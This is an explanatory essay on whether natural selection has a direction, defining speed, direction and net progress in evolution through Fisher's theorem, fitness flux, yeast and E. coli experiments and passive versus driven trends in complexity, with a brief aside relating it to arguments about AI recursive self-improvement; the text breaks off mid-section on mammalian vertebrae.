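# Whether natural selection has a direction, and what it means for optimisation speed

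## What do speed, direction and progress mean for an optimisation process?

Natural selection is the change in a population that results when heritable differences affect how many offspring its members leave. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace made the idea public in 1858. It explains eyes, wings and camouflage without a designer. Biologists still disagree about whether its history has a direction, and the disagreement has spread beyond biology because some writers treat the record of evolution as evidence about how fast AI systems might improve themselves. People on all sides use "direction", "speed" and "progress" loosely, but a few simple cases can give each word a fixed meaning.

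### Selection, drift and the fitness landscape

Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, begins from the summary that biologists cite most often, which the geneticist Richard Lewontin gave in 1970. Lewontin named three conditions for evolution by natural selection: individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour; the different types survive and reproduce at different rates; and offspring tend to resemble their parents in how well they survive and reproduce.

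The peppered moth meets all three. It rests on bark by day, and nearly all peppered moths in Britain were once pale and speckled. A mutation, an accidental change in the DNA, produced a black form, which collectors recorded in Manchester in 1848. Soot had darkened the trees there, so birds found the pale moths more easily. By 1895, about 98% of Manchester's peppered moths were black. After the clean-air laws of the 1950s, the bark grew paler and the black form declined.

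To answer sceptics who had long doubted that birds had much to do with the change in peppered moths' colour, the biologist Michael Majerus released 4,864 moths over six years in a Cambridgeshire garden. He released them at natural densities, on branches where they could choose their own resting places, and four hours after sunrise he counted which had gone. *Selective bird predation on the peppered moth* (Cook, Grant and colleagues, 2012) analysed his data after his death. It estimated a black moth's chance of surviving the day at 91% of a pale moth's, with a 95% confidence interval of 84 to 97%. Majerus had watched birds take about a quarter of the moths that disappeared. Over the same years, 2002 to 2007, the black form's share of the local population fell from 10% to 1%.

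Fitness is the expected number of offspring of a type, and relative fitness is that number divided by the population average. A type with relative fitness above 1 becomes more common. To compare two types, geneticists use a selection coefficient, *s*. If black moths leave 90 offspring for every 100 that pale moths leave, *s* is 0.1 against the black form. *Estimation of Selection Intensity Against Dark Color Forms of the Spittlebug* compares selection during the black moth's rise and its later fall. J. B. S. Haldane's estimate for the rise was 0.332 in favour of black, while estimates for the fall, from 26 places in Britain, average 0.113 against it. Both are large for wild populations, where a disadvantage of one or two per cent is not unusual.

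The definition includes the word "expected" because chance can also change how common a type is. A storm might kill more black moths than pale ones even though colour made no difference to their chances. The black form would then become rarer through genetic drift, the random change in the frequencies of gene variants in a finite population. This is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* defines selection by its cause, requiring that one type out-reproduce another because it is fitter in their common environment. Drift is strongest in small populations, just as ten coin tosses are far more likely than ten thousand to give 70% heads.

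In 1932 the geneticist Sewall Wright introduced the fitness landscape, the picture that most later discussion uses. Each possible genotype has a height equal to its fitness, and genotypes that differ by one mutation sit next to each other. Selection tends to move a population uphill one mutation at a time, so the population can get stuck on a local peak, a genotype that no single mutation improves. For example, if two genes each come in two versions, and the genotype *ab* has fitness 1.0, *Ab* and *aB* have 0.9, and *AB* has 1.2, then a population of *ab* is on a local peak. Reaching *AB* takes two mutations, and whichever comes first lowers fitness. Selection works against that first mutation, but drift sometimes carries a small population across the dip.

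The picture also treats the fitness landscape as fixed, but real landscapes change over time, which matters for any talk of progress. Soot raised the fitness of black moths in Manchester, and clean air lowered it again.

### Optimisation, measured in bits

*Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on the site Read the Sequences, describes an optimisation process as one that hits small targets in a large space of possibilities. For example, a car's parts put together at random would almost never make something that travels, so a working car is evidence that some process did better than random assembly. Engineers and natural selection can both be optimisation processes in this sense, though only engineers have foresight. Yudkowsky acknowledges that the description is approximate, since neither people nor evolution rank outcomes consistently.

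In *Measuring Optimization Power*, an essay of 2008, he attaches a number to this. List the possible outcomes, rank them, and count those at least as good as the one that the process reached. Then

bits = log₂ (all outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good).

Finding the one best design among 1,024 takes 10 bits, because ten halvings reduce 1,024 to 1. Landing anywhere in the best 32 takes only 5. Twenty bits correspond to a target of about one in a million. The same unit serves for a single round of selection: a breeder who keeps 2 puppies out of 16 has halved the possibilities three times and applied 3 bits. (How many bits a wild population can add in a generation depends on how many offspring it can afford to lose.)

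One fair objection to the measure is that somebody has to supply both the ranking and the list of possibilities. *How to measure optimisation power* asks what a "million random tries" would consist of, and nobody can write down that list for a car or a moth. A reader of the 2008 essay raised another objection: a process that climbs the only hill in a space gets the same score as one that finds the highest of many hills in an equally large space, although the second task looks much harder. Yudkowsky replied that he meant to measure how small the target was, not how hard the terrain would be for a particular search.

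A reader of his companion essay, *Optimization*, made a different complaint: if the score ignores time and the number of trials, exhaustive search, which tries everything, usually scores highest. The essay itself offers a remedy, which is to divide the bits by the resources spent. By that standard Yudkowsky rates evolution far below human engineers, even though no engineer can yet build a butterfly. Bits alone therefore measure how rare a result is, and measuring pace also requires a clock or a count of generations.

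### Three senses of direction

A process has a *local direction* when something pushes its material one way at the next step. It shows a *trend* when one quantity keeps changing the same way over many steps, whatever the cause. It has an *aim* when it represents some end state or corrects itself towards one, as a thermostat does when it switches the heating on because a room is colder than its setting.

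The moths had a local direction throughout, towards black in the Manchester of 1880 and towards pale in the Cambridgeshire of 2005. At either date, a biologist who knew the colour of the bark and the habits of the birds could have predicted which form would become more common in the next generation. But there is no lasting trend in colour across the whole period, because the black form went from rare to dominant in the industrial districts and then declined towards rarity again. Someone with records only from 1848 to 1895 would see a steady trend towards black wings, but would be wrong to expect it to last through the following century.

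The moths had no aim either, and no part of the process represented blackness as a goal. Once the bark had paled, no mechanism kept the population black. This is still true if we call selection an optimisation process, because the ranking of genotypes by fitness is a biologist's description of which types out-reproduce which, and selection works without the moths having access to it.

Selection is not blind by definition, because Lewontin's three conditions require variation but do not restrict its source. A laboratory could design a hundred strains of bacteria, each with a change that the staff expect to be useful, and let them compete in one flask. The strains would differ, they would multiply at different rates, and daughter cells would resemble their parents, so all three conditions would hold even though the variants were designed with considerable foresight. The causal definition in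 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also includes this case, since the winning strains would win because they are fitter.

One could fix the definition by requiring that variants arise without regard to their usefulness, or keep it broad and treat this blindness as a fact about mutation in nature.

How we define natural selection affects what we can learn from evolution about other processes. If the definition requires variation to be blind, a research team that proposes ideas, tests them and keeps the best is not doing natural selection, and the biological record applies to its work only by analogy. If the definition also allows variation that isn't blind, the team's work can count as selection with a better supply of variants, provided that its ideas are copied with their differences intact. Biological evolution may then be slow more because of its poor supply of variants than because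 of the sorting. The broader definition seems more useful because it distinguishes how variants arise from how the environment sorts them, and the two can vary independently.

### Speed, acceleration and net progress

Speed is the amount of change per unit of time, regardless of direction. Acceleration is a change in speed. Net progress is the improvement left at the end of a period. A process can have high speed and acceleration but make very little net progress.

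Two walkers can move at the same speed and finish at very different distances from where they started. If each takes 100 steps of one unit, a walker who always goes east finishes 100 units from the start, while one who picks a new random direction before every step typically finishes about 10 units away. The random walker's squared distance is the sum of 100 terms of size 1, one for each step, plus many terms that compare the directions of two different steps. Those comparison terms are as often negative as positive and cancel on average, so the average squared distance is 100, which gives the typical distance of about 10.

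If both walk four times as fast for the same length of time, the eastbound walker covers 400 units. The random walker takes 400 steps and ends about 20 units from where it started, since the square root of 400 is 20. Quadrupling the random walker's speed only doubles its distance from the start, and doesn't make it any more likely to end up in the east.

If the random walker also has a mean eastward drift of a tenth of a unit per step, the drift contributes about 10 units after 100 steps. This is about the same as the random wandering, so an observer could easily miss it. After 10,000 steps, the drift has contributed about 1,000 units and the wandering only about 100. A weak direction is therefore easier to detect in a long record than in a short one. The moths were the reverse case, because their strong direction was visible in a short record but disappeared in a long one.

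However far the eastbound walker gets from the start, the walk is progress only if improvement lies to the east. Judging that requires a standard of improvement that stays fixed while the process moves.

Relative fitness cannot serve as a measure of progress. It compares each type with the present average, so its population average is always 1, even after a million years of adaptation. Comparing each new type with the one it replaced is not much safer, because types can replace one another in a cycle. *Evolutionary games, climate and the generation of diversity* (Friedman, Magnani and colleagues, 2017) examines side-blotched lizards in California, whose males come in three throat colours with three ways of getting mates. Aggressive orange males hold large territories and displace blue males. Yellow males mimic females and slip into the orange males' territories. Blue males defeat yellow males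 by guarding their mates and cooperating with their neighbours. The frequencies of the three colours cycle every four to five years.

If we score these lizards by whether the type now spreading can beat the type it is replacing, the answer is yes every time, yet after three replacements the population is back at its original colour. Yudkowsky's *Optimization* does not count such a cycle as optimisation, because if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, there is no consistent ranking for the process to climb. Friedman and colleagues find that in constant weather and at constant density, the three colours would settle within about eight years near 38% orange, 40% blue and 22% yellow. A population that returns to a balance comes closer to having an aim than the moths did. But hot summers and crowding shift the balance point from year to year, in some years so far that one colour would be heading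 for local extinction, and the proportions of the three colours shift with it.

A better way to measure progress is to compare a population with its own ancestor. In 1988 an experiment began with twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, all from a single strain. Each day the experimenters move 1% of every population into fresh medium, and every 500 generations they freeze a sample. Frozen bacteria revive when thawed, so the experimenters can grow a modern population in one flask with its ancestor and count which increases its share. *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* describes how fitness relative to the ancestor kept rising through 50,000 generations without levelling off at a maximum. Because the ancestor stays the same throughout, the improvement is net progress on that scale.

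Even this scale becomes less reliable as the bacteria become much fitter than their ancestor, because the ancestor's numbers in the shared flask become too small to count precisely, as Wiser and Lenski (2015) point out in *A Comparison of Methods to Measure Fitness in Escherichia coli*. The result also holds for only one measure. According to *The stagnation paradox*, people often mistakenly take it to mean that the newer strains grow better in general. When grown in separate flasks, the evolved populations yield fewer cells than the ancestor did, partly because their cells are larger. Both measurements use a fixed standard, but only one shows improvement, so a claim of progress is incomplete without a stated measure.

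### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems improving the design of AI systems, with the improved systems making the next improvements. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* restates the mathematician I. J. Good's thesis that a sufficiently advanced machine could build a smarter version of itself, which could build a smarter one still, and so on until the machines far surpassed human intelligence. Whether this would happen depends on how much further improvement each gain in ability makes possible.

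Arguments about optimisation speed turn to evolution largely because it offers a long record of an optimisation process that produced human intelligence. The usual worry about Good's sequence is that each step might require exponentially more effort than the last. The Read the Sequences essay replies that natural selection pressed on our ancestors with roughly constant force, yet later gains in intelligence do not seem to have taken exponentially longer than earlier ones. It adds that evolution almost never altered its own workings and sped up on the few occasions when it did, as with the arrival of sex, whereas an AI that redesigned itself would alter its workings all the time. Yudkowsky calls this "mere analogic reasoning", good at best for qualitative predictions. The argument also depends on the quantities defined above, since it assumes that the pressure on the human line was steady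 and that gains in intelligence can be compared on a fixed scale.

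## Does natural selection push a population in a definite direction?

The argument from human evolution is based on the assumption that selection pushes with steady strength. Geneticists have equations for that push, and they work well over a single generation. But over many generations, a series of real improvements can leave a population no better off than when it started, or worse off.

### Equations for one generation

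The breeder's equation is the simplest:

R = h²S.

S is the selection differential, the difference in average between the animals that become parents and the whole population. R is the response, the change in the average from one generation to the next. The heritability, h², is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genes whose effects add up, so that parents pass them on reliably. If a breeder of beetles picks parents whose horns are 5 mm longer than average, and the heritability is 0.4, the next generation's horns will average 0.4 × 5 = 2 mm longer. The other 3 mm came from things such as a good diet, which the offspring do not inherit.

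George Price, an American chemist turned population geneticist, published a more general equation in 1970:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) ÷ w̄ + E(w × Δz) ÷ w̄.

An individual's value for some trait is z, its number of offspring is w, and a bar marks a population average, so Δz̄ is the change in the average trait. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive when individuals with a high z tend to leave more offspring. Δz without a bar is the difference between an individual's trait value and the average value among its offspring, and E stands for an average over the population. The covariance part measures selection, along with any luck in who bred, and the other part measures imperfect inheritance. For the beetles, the two parts are +5 mm and −3 mm.

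Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, derives Price's equation from the rule for how a product changes when both factors change. The equation therefore holds for any population, but it yields no predictions until someone works out the covariance from the biology.

In 1979 the geneticist Russell Lande extended the breeder's equation to many traits at once and gave it the form of a climb:

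Δz̄ = Gβ.

Now z̄ is a list of trait averages. The selection gradient, β, is a list of slopes. Each slope is how steeply the logarithm of mean fitness rises when one trait's average increases and the others stay fixed. G is a table of the additive genetic variance in each trait and the covariance between each pair. The covariance is large when the same genes affect both traits.

Suppose selection on a bird favours longer wings, with a slope of +1, and lighter bodies, with a slope of −0.5. Both traits have a genetic variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.8 because genes that lengthen the wing also tend to add weight. Wing length changes by 1 × 1 + 0.8 × (−0.5) = +0.6, and body weight changes by 0.8 × 1 + 1 × (−0.5) = +0.3. The birds get heavier even though selection favours lightness. Their fitness still increases, because they gain more from longer wings than they lose from extra weight,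 but the available genetic variation keeps them from changing in the direction that would increase fitness fastest.

Grafen (2020), in *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection*, models a single trait with a best value. The population's average moves towards that value at a rate equal to the distance between them times the genetic variance, divided by τ², a number that is larger when selection is weaker. If the best value moves steadily, as it might in a warming climate, the average ends up moving in a constant direction at a constant speed, always the same distance behind. With a genetic variance of 0.5 mm², a τ² of 20 mm² and a best value that moves 0.01 mm per generation, the lag settles at 0.4 mm.

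Selection therefore has a local direction in a fairly strict sense. Anyone who knows the slopes and the genetic variation can calculate how the population's average traits will change next. But both can change as the population evolves or its surroundings change, so later predictions need new measurements.

### Fisher's fundamental theorem

In 1930 the statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher published his fundamental theorem of natural selection, which he thought comparable to the second law of thermodynamics. According to the theorem, the rate at which selection raises mean fitness equals the additive genetic variance in fitness. *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* gives a short derivation. The effect of selection on any heritable quantity is that quantity's covariance with fitness. If the quantity is the heritable part of fitness, the covariance becomes a variance, which is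 never negative.

If two equally common types breed true and leave 1.0 and 1.2 offspring each, their mean fitness is 1.1. Fitness here is the actual number of offspring, not relative fitness, so its average can change. Each type is 0.1 from the mean, so the variance is 0.1² = 0.01. After one generation, the fitter type makes up 1.2 ÷ 2.2, or about 54.5%, of the population, and the mean has risen by 0.009 to about 1.109. This rise equals the variance divided by the mean, 0.01 ÷ 1.1. Selection uses up the variance that drives it. By the time the fitter type makes up 90% of the population, the variance has dropped to 0.0036 and the next rise will be only about 0.003.

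Many readers took the theorem to mean that populations always become fitter. Fisher meant something narrower, which Frank writes as

Δw̄ = b·Δp + p′·Δb.

The p's are the frequencies of the genes, p′ is their frequencies a generation later, and the b's are the average effects of each gene on fitness. Fisher credited natural selection with b·Δp alone, the change due to gene frequencies when each gene's effect is held at its starting value. He assigned all changes in those effects to the environment, even when selection caused them by changing which genes were common. Frank notes that Fisher opened his book by insisting that natural selection is not evolution. In 1941 Fisher complained that Sewall Wright persistently misread him on this point, since how average fitness evolves had never been his subject.

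Ten pages after the theorem, Fisher did give an equation for the total change, which Grafen has revived:

dM/dt = W − D − M/C.

M is mean fitness, and W is the additive genetic variance in fitness, the term that comes from the theorem. D is the rate at which the environment deteriorates, and M/C, where C is a constant, accounts for crowding. If D is larger than W, mean fitness can fall even while selection works exactly as the theorem describes. Grafen's model shows that Fisher's equation is still incomplete, because selection also raises mean fitness by removing extreme individuals on both sides of the best value, while new mutations lower it by spreading the population out again.

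Baez (2021), in *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, finds that the variance in fitness equals the square of the speed at which the make-up of the population changes, provided that types breed true and selection is the only process at work. Speed is measured on a scale that counts a given shift in a type's frequency as larger when the type is rare. The result holds even if each type's fitness depends on how common the others are. Baez concludes that variance in fitness guarantees that the population changes, but mean fitness may not rise.

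### How mean fitness can stall or fall

*The stagnation paradox* splits the total change differently. The first part is the difference between how well the new and old types do in the old type's surroundings, which is positive because otherwise the new type would not spread. The second part is the change in how well the new type does once it is surrounded by its own kind. This is usually negative, because its competitors are now as good as it is.

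*The stagnation paradox* gives the example of a new type with a 70% advantage in a population capped at two million. While the new type is rare, each of its members leaves about 1.7 offspring for every one left by a member of the ancestral type. Once the ancestral type has gone, the population is still two million, and each individual on average only replaces itself. The gain of 0.7 and the loss of 0.7 cancel, so mean fitness, measured by counting individuals, never rises.

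The loss can also exceed the gain. Trees compete for light by growing tall, but a forest of tall trees catches no more sunlight than a low mat of plants would, and it has spent energy on trunks. Suppose a short tree among short trees leaves 1.5 offspring and a tall one leaves 1.8, while among tall trees a short one leaves 0.9 and a tall one leaves 1.2. In either forest, a tall tree leaves 0.3 more offspring than a short one, so tallness spreads until every tree is tall, and mean fitness falls from 1.5 to 1.2.

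*Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics* gives recombination, the reshuffling of genes in sexual reproduction, as another way for mean fitness to fall. In the earlier two-peaked landscape, *ab* has a fitness of 1.0, *AB* has 1.2, and the mixtures *Ab* and *aB* have 0.9. A population that is half *ab* and half *AB* has a mean fitness of 1.1, which selection alone would raise to 1.109 in one generation. But if the survivors mate at random and the two genes recombine freely, about a quarter of the offspring are *Ab* or *aB*, and the mean drops to about 1.06.

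### Improvements that do not add up

The side-blotched lizards show that types can beat one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Programs that learn a game by playing against themselves can cycle too. But the lizards' three colours coexist, so their cycle doesn't show whether a population can repeatedly improve on its parents and still end up losing to its distant ancestors.

In 1983, Charlotte Paquin and Julian Adams reported that mean fitness had declined in some evolving yeast populations. They grew the yeast in vessels with a constant trickle of fresh medium, in which glucose was scarce, and took samples as one successful type appeared to replace another. *Hunger Artists* recounts that in some runs the fitness gains of successive types were not additive. Paquin and Adams concluded that interactions between the beneficial mutations had caused the decline.

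Paquin and Adams may not have sampled ancestors and their descendants. They counted four complete replacements in 245 generations in one kind of yeast and six in 305 in another. But Buskirk, Rokes and Lang (2020), in *Adaptive evolution of nontransitive fitness in yeast*, point out that even the strongest mutation known under those conditions, with an advantage of about 30%, would need at least 150 generations to take over a population of four billion cells. Several lineages were probably growing side by side, which would make the yeast more like the lizards. The objection seems strong because it rests on simple arithmetic about how fast a type can spread.

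Buskirk and colleagues had a better test because they could revive a population's frozen ancestors. Their yeast came from an experiment in which about 600 populations had evolved for 1,000 generations in a glucose-rich medium. They took a founder, a clone from generation 335 and a clone from generation 1,000 from one of these populations. They picked each clone just after a single type had taken over, so that it would be in the direct line of descent. Then they grew the founder and the clones together in pairs for 50 generations.

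The clone from generation 335 was 3.8% fitter than the founder, and the clone from generation 1,000 was 1.2% fitter than the one from generation 335. But when the generation-1,000 clone competed against the founder, it often lost, and it won only when it started above a certain share of the mixture. If the gains had added up, it would have beaten the founder by about 5%.

The cause was a virus inside the yeast cells. The founder's virus made a toxin and protected its host against that toxin. By generation 335 the yeast had stopped making the toxin but kept the protection, and by generation 1,000 it had lost both. Each newer clone was safe from the one just before it, but the founder could still poison the latest clone. When the experimenters removed the virus from the founder, the latest clone beat the founder by 4.3%, whatever the starting mixture.

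The virus had decayed through selection among the copies inside each yeast cell. Each cell holds about a hundred copies, and broken versions crowded out working ones without detectably harming the yeast. This selection destroyed the toxin, which the yeast would need only against its ancestors, even as selection among yeast cells improved the yeast's own genes. About half of 142 populations in the experiment lost some or all of their killing ability, and about a tenth lost both the toxin and the protection.

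Greig and Ono (2021), in *Failure to progress*, say these experiments confirm that natural selection can sometimes reduce fitness. That is true when the evolved clone is compared with the founder that carried the virus, but the same clone was clearly fitter than the virus-free founder. Buskirk and colleagues know of no other confirmed case along a line of descent, so nobody can yet say how common such reversals are.

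Fitness advantages may often fail to add up among strains in general. *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous* compares strains in threes, using the advantages of two strains over a third to predict how the two would do against each other. In several combinations the prediction was around 20% too high or too low, an error several times the yeast's entire expected gain.

### The Red Queen and evolution to extinction

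Competing species can also cancel a population's gains. In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen examined how long groups of related organisms last in the fossil record. He argued that a group's risk of extinction stays roughly constant however long it has already survived. If adaptation made groups steadily better at surviving, we would expect that risk to fall. To explain this, he proposed that every species' enemies and competitors keep evolving too, so each species must keep adapting just to keep up with them. He called this the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run as fast as she can to stay where she is.

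In Fisher's equation, this amounts to a deterioration D that keeps pace with W. The fossil evidence is indirect, though, because the risk would also stay constant if most extinctions were bad luck that no adaptation could prevent. (Whether the history of life shows trends of other kinds is a separate question.)

In principle, adaptation can also drive a population extinct, which theorists call evolutionary suicide. If tall trees surrounded by other tall trees left 0.9 offspring on average, and short trees among them left 0.6, the tall trees would still outreproduce the short ones, but the forest would shrink every generation. It would disappear only if the harm continued as the number of trees fell. The harm probably would not continue, because a thinning forest lets in more light.

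Contests over mates are a more plausible route, because males can gain by beating or harassing others without adding to the number of young. *The stagnation paradox* cites evidence that large horns raise the risk of extinction among cattle, antelopes and their relatives. But it also describes a survey of laboratory experiments in which sexual selection's effects on fitness ranged from harmful to beneficial.

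### What does increase

Mathematicians and physicists have looked for quantities that increase even when mean fitness does not. The biologist Yoh Iwasa proposed one he called free fitness, by analogy with free energy in physics. It is the average fitness, scaled by population size, minus the relative entropy, which measures how far selection has shifted the range of likely outcomes from what mutation and drift alone would produce.

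Imagine a large number of small, separate populations, each carrying either the better or the worse version of one gene. Under mutation and drift alone, half would carry each. With weak selection they settle at three quarters better and one quarter worse, because mutation and drift keep replacing some of the better versions. On a scale that gives the better version a fitness of 1.10 and the worse one 0, the populations could start in three ways:

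| Populations with the better version | Average fitness | Relative entropy | Free fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.10 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Half | 0.55 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Three quarters (equilibrium) | 0.82 | 0.13 | 0.69 |

When a population starts out perfectly adapted, its average fitness falls from 1.10 to 0.82, but its free fitness rises from 0.41 to 0.69. *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) describes evolution under these conditions as maximising the average logarithm of fitness while limiting how far selection can pull populations away from neutral outcomes.

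According to *Evolution of molecular phenotypes under stabilizing selection* (2013), free fitness is certain to rise only if the fitness landscape stays fixed and the process has an equilibrium. *Natural selection. V. How to read the fundamental equations of evolutionary change* (2012) makes the broader claim that there is no universal law of increasing fitness in evolution.

In *Fitness flux and ubiquity of adaptive evolution*, Mustonen and Lässig allow the landscape to change. For each small step in a population's history, they multiply the change in a type's frequency by its selective advantage at that moment. The sum of these products is the cumulative fitness flux, Φ. A type that completely replaces another under constant selection adds its selection coefficient to Φ.

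On a fixed landscape, Φ is the difference in height between the end and the start. If five mutations separate two genotypes, they could spread in 120 possible orders, all giving the same total. In a rock-paper-scissors cycle, Φ can grow with no net change in the population. If each replacement has an advantage of 5%, one full circle adds 15% to Φ and returns the population to where it began. The measured advantages likewise give the yeast line a Φ of +5%, even though the latest clone often loses to the founder.

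The fitness flux theorem puts a lower limit on the average of Φ:

N⟨Φ⟩ ≥ ΔH.

N is the effective population size, and the angle brackets denote an average over all the population's possible histories. ΔH is the change in relative entropy between the start and the end. When the distribution of possible populations is no longer changing, ΔH is zero, so the average flux cannot be negative. *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) describes the result as an extension of Fisher's theorem, because it includes drift and holds even when selection is weak.

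Mustonen and Lässig assume that mutation and drift would reach an equilibrium without selection. They allow that a single population can have a negative flux by chance, and that the average flux can turn negative while a population is shrinking, because drift then becomes stronger. The theorem gives selection a direction under very general conditions, but the quantity that increases is a running total of responses to selection. Like the distance on a car's odometer, it can increase even when a population ends up back where it started.

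### Does selection maximise anything?

Biologists who study behaviour often assume that animals act as if they were trying to maximise their fitness, and this assumption has been very productive. Grafen has spent decades trying to give it a mathematical basis in what he calls the formal Darwinism project. He connects a description of a population as changing gene frequencies with a description of it as individuals choosing the best available strategy. For example, if every individual already does the best it can, selection should produce no expected change in gene frequencies, and no available alternative should be able to spread.

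Grafen defends Fisher's partial change on similar grounds. Darwin claimed that selection is an improving process, and making that claim precise requires separating the effect of selection from everything else that happens to a population. Fisher offered a way to do this, and Grafen complains that Fisher's critics have offered no alternative. Andy Gardner takes the same side in *The purpose of adaptation*. He reads Fisher's theorem as the formal basis for the view that organisms appear designed to maximise their fitness, though he adds that they need not fully achieve this.

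The critics accept the mathematics but doubt that it supports the conclusion. Price and the geneticist Warren Ewens saw little biological value in a formula for only part of the change in mean fitness. The philosophers Samir Okasha and Cédric Paternotte argued in 2014 that Grafen's links between selection and optimal behaviour hold even when genetics prevents a population from reaching the optimum. For example, individuals with two different versions of a gene might have fitness 1.0, and those with two identical copies 0.9. Under random mating, only half the population can have the best combination, and mean fitness settles at 0.95. Selection then stops changing gene frequencies, even though half the individuals still have fitness 0.9.

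Biologists may reasonably begin by asking what a trait would look like if it were optimal, but the claim that selection reliably produces optimal traits is much stronger. The philosopher Jonathan Birch draws this distinction in *The inclusive fitness controversy*. He doubts the stronger claim, because cumulative improvement depends on how stable the environment is, how strong drift is, and which genes underlie the trait.

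A later paper from the formal Darwinism project, *Defining fitness in an uncertain world*, proves a version of the fundamental theorem for more complicated populations but gives no explicit results about maximisation. It expresses hope for a more direct argument that would not depend on particular genetic assumptions.

Frank sees no way to settle the matter, since some people find it useful to isolate one force from its system and others find it misleading. He notes that the standard method for training neural networks also calculates the effect of changing each parameter while holding the others fixed. He seems right that such partial calculations are valuable. But the dispute over maximisation is also partly empirical, because whether selection improves a trait over many generations depends on conditions that biologists can check, and Birch has the stronger case on that part.

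The long-running *E. coli* populations come close to ideal conditions because they are large and live in a steady environment. They kept gaining fitness relative to their ancestor, but *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* reports that these gains slowed over time. The yeast lived in a steady laboratory environment too, but selection was also acting on the viruses inside their cells.

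## Has evolution moved in one direction over the history of life?

The *E. coli* and yeast experiments cover thousands of generations, but life has existed for nearly four billion years. Over that time, its largest and most complex forms have become far larger and more complex. Darwin expected natural selection to carry bodies and minds "towards perfection". Biologists have since disagreed about whether selection drove life in that direction, and even about whether the rise in complexity requires any force favouring it.

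### Orthogenesis

In the late nineteenth century, many biologists explained long evolutionary trends by orthogenesis, an inner tendency of organisms to evolve along a fixed course. The German zoologist Wilhelm Haacke coined the word in 1893, and Theodor Eimer popularised it. Eimer pointed to trends that seemed to bring no advantage, and some of his supporters believed that such a trend could drive a species to extinction. In the boldest versions, such as Carl Nägeli's "inner perfecting principle", evolution had an aim, while others required only a bias in how organisms vary.

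Horses were a favourite example of orthogenesis, the idea that an inner drive pushes evolution in one direction, because their skeletons seemed to form a straight line from a small animal with several toes to the large one-toed horse of today. Later fossils showed a branching history instead. For the first 35 million of their 55 million years, horses weighed roughly 10 to 50 kg and showed no significant change in size. After that, some lineages grew, some stayed the same and some shrank. The fossils of other groups also branched, and nobody found a mechanism for the inner drive. Genetics then explained heredity without one. In 1948 Ernst Mayr, who edited the journal *Evolution*, advised against using the word "orthogenesis" because so many geneticists took it to imply a supernatural force.

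### Spread from a lower limit

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that complexity could rise without any bias towards it. In Scientific American, he wrote that life began next to a "left wall", the simplest form that chemistry and physics allow. Lineages that later became simpler moved to levels of complexity that other organisms already had, while the few that became more complex had room to go further. Even so, bacteria remain the most common form of life.

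Suppose 16 lineages all start at complexity level 1, the lowest possible. At each step, half the lineages at every level move up by one and half move down by one, except that the half at level 1 that would move down stay where they are. After four steps, level 1 is still the most common, with six lineages, while four are at level 2, four at level 3, one at level 4 and one at level 5. The average has risen from 1 to about 2.2 and the maximum from 1 to 5, although the only asymmetry is that lineages cannot fall below level 1.

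This is a passive trend, in which an average or a maximum rises because lineages spread without direction away from a lower limit. In a driven trend, it rises because most lineages tend to increase. If three quarters of the lineages moved up at every step, level 1 would gradually empty.

Calling a trend "passive" excludes only an upward bias that most lineages share. Selection can still be strong in every lineage, and it might favour complexity in one place and simplicity in another. Tapeworms, for example, absorb food that their hosts have digested, and have lost their guts. Gould (2001), in *The Pattern of Life's History*, stressed how much of evolution runs towards simpler bodies.

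Body size in mammals seems to fit Gould's account. In *Approaches to Macroevolution*, Jablonski (2017) says that spread away from a lower bound best explains the rise in their average size. Mammals today include elephants and sperm whales, but their most common size is only about 100 g.

### Telling a passive trend from a driven one

In 1991 the biologist Daniel McShea argued that his colleagues had almost no evidence for the rise in complexity that most of them took for granted. Veit, Gascoigne and Salguero-Gómez (2025), in *Evolution, Complexity, and Life History Theory*, report that most biologists continued to believe complexity had risen. McShea responded by developing tests that could distinguish the two kinds of trend.

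The simplest test is whether the minimum complexity of living things has risen. A driven trend should usually raise the minimum along with the average and the maximum, whereas a passive trend leaves it near the lower limit. Bacteria are still here, so the minimum for life as a whole has not risen much. This result isn't decisive, because a few lineages that stayed simple could hide an upward bias in all the others.

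Comparing ancestors with their descendants and counting the changes in each direction is more informative. A passive trend should produce about as many decreases in complexity as increases. *Evolutionary Trends* explains that the ancestors must start well above the lower limit, because the descendants of the simplest possible organism can only be more complex, whatever the cause.

Such counts can also reveal a downward bias. *Body Size Reductions in Nonmammalian Eutheriodont Therapsids* applied the method to the therocephalians, extinct relatives of mammals that lived around the time of the largest known mass extinction. Body size fell 25 times and rose 9 times along the branches of their family tree. The ancestors' sizes are estimates, since nobody can identify the ancestral species among the fossils.

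McShea's other test uses the shape of the distribution. In the example with 16 lineages, the distribution is skewed to the right, with most values low and a thin tail of higher ones. If the lower limit alone causes the skew, a subgroup that lives far from that limit should be roughly symmetrical. If most lineages share an upward bias, the subgroups should be skewed to the right as well. Wang (2001), in *Quantifying Passive and Driven Large-Scale Evolutionary Trends*, turned this into a method for dividing a trend into a driven part, which is the skew within subgroups, and a passive part, which is the skew that comes from differences between them.

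Species can also differ in how often they split or die out. If ten small species each leave one descendant species and ten large ones each leave two, the share of large species rises from a half to two thirds, although no lineage has changed size. Jablonski describes research on hoofed mammals in Europe and North America in which maximum size rose but there were few increases within lineages, which points to sorting among species.

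### Two studies of the mammalian backbone

A backbone is made of repeated parts, so researchers can measure how much the parts differ. Jones, Angielczyk and Pierce (2019) did this in *Stepwise shifts underlie evolutionary trends in morphological complexity* for 35 living mammals and 15 extinct relatives from the older group that gave rise to mammals. They used 15 measurements of each vertebra between the top of the neck and the pelvis to calculate each animal's vertebral complexity (how much its vertebrae differ in shape) and organisation (which included how clearly the vertebrae fall into distinct regions).

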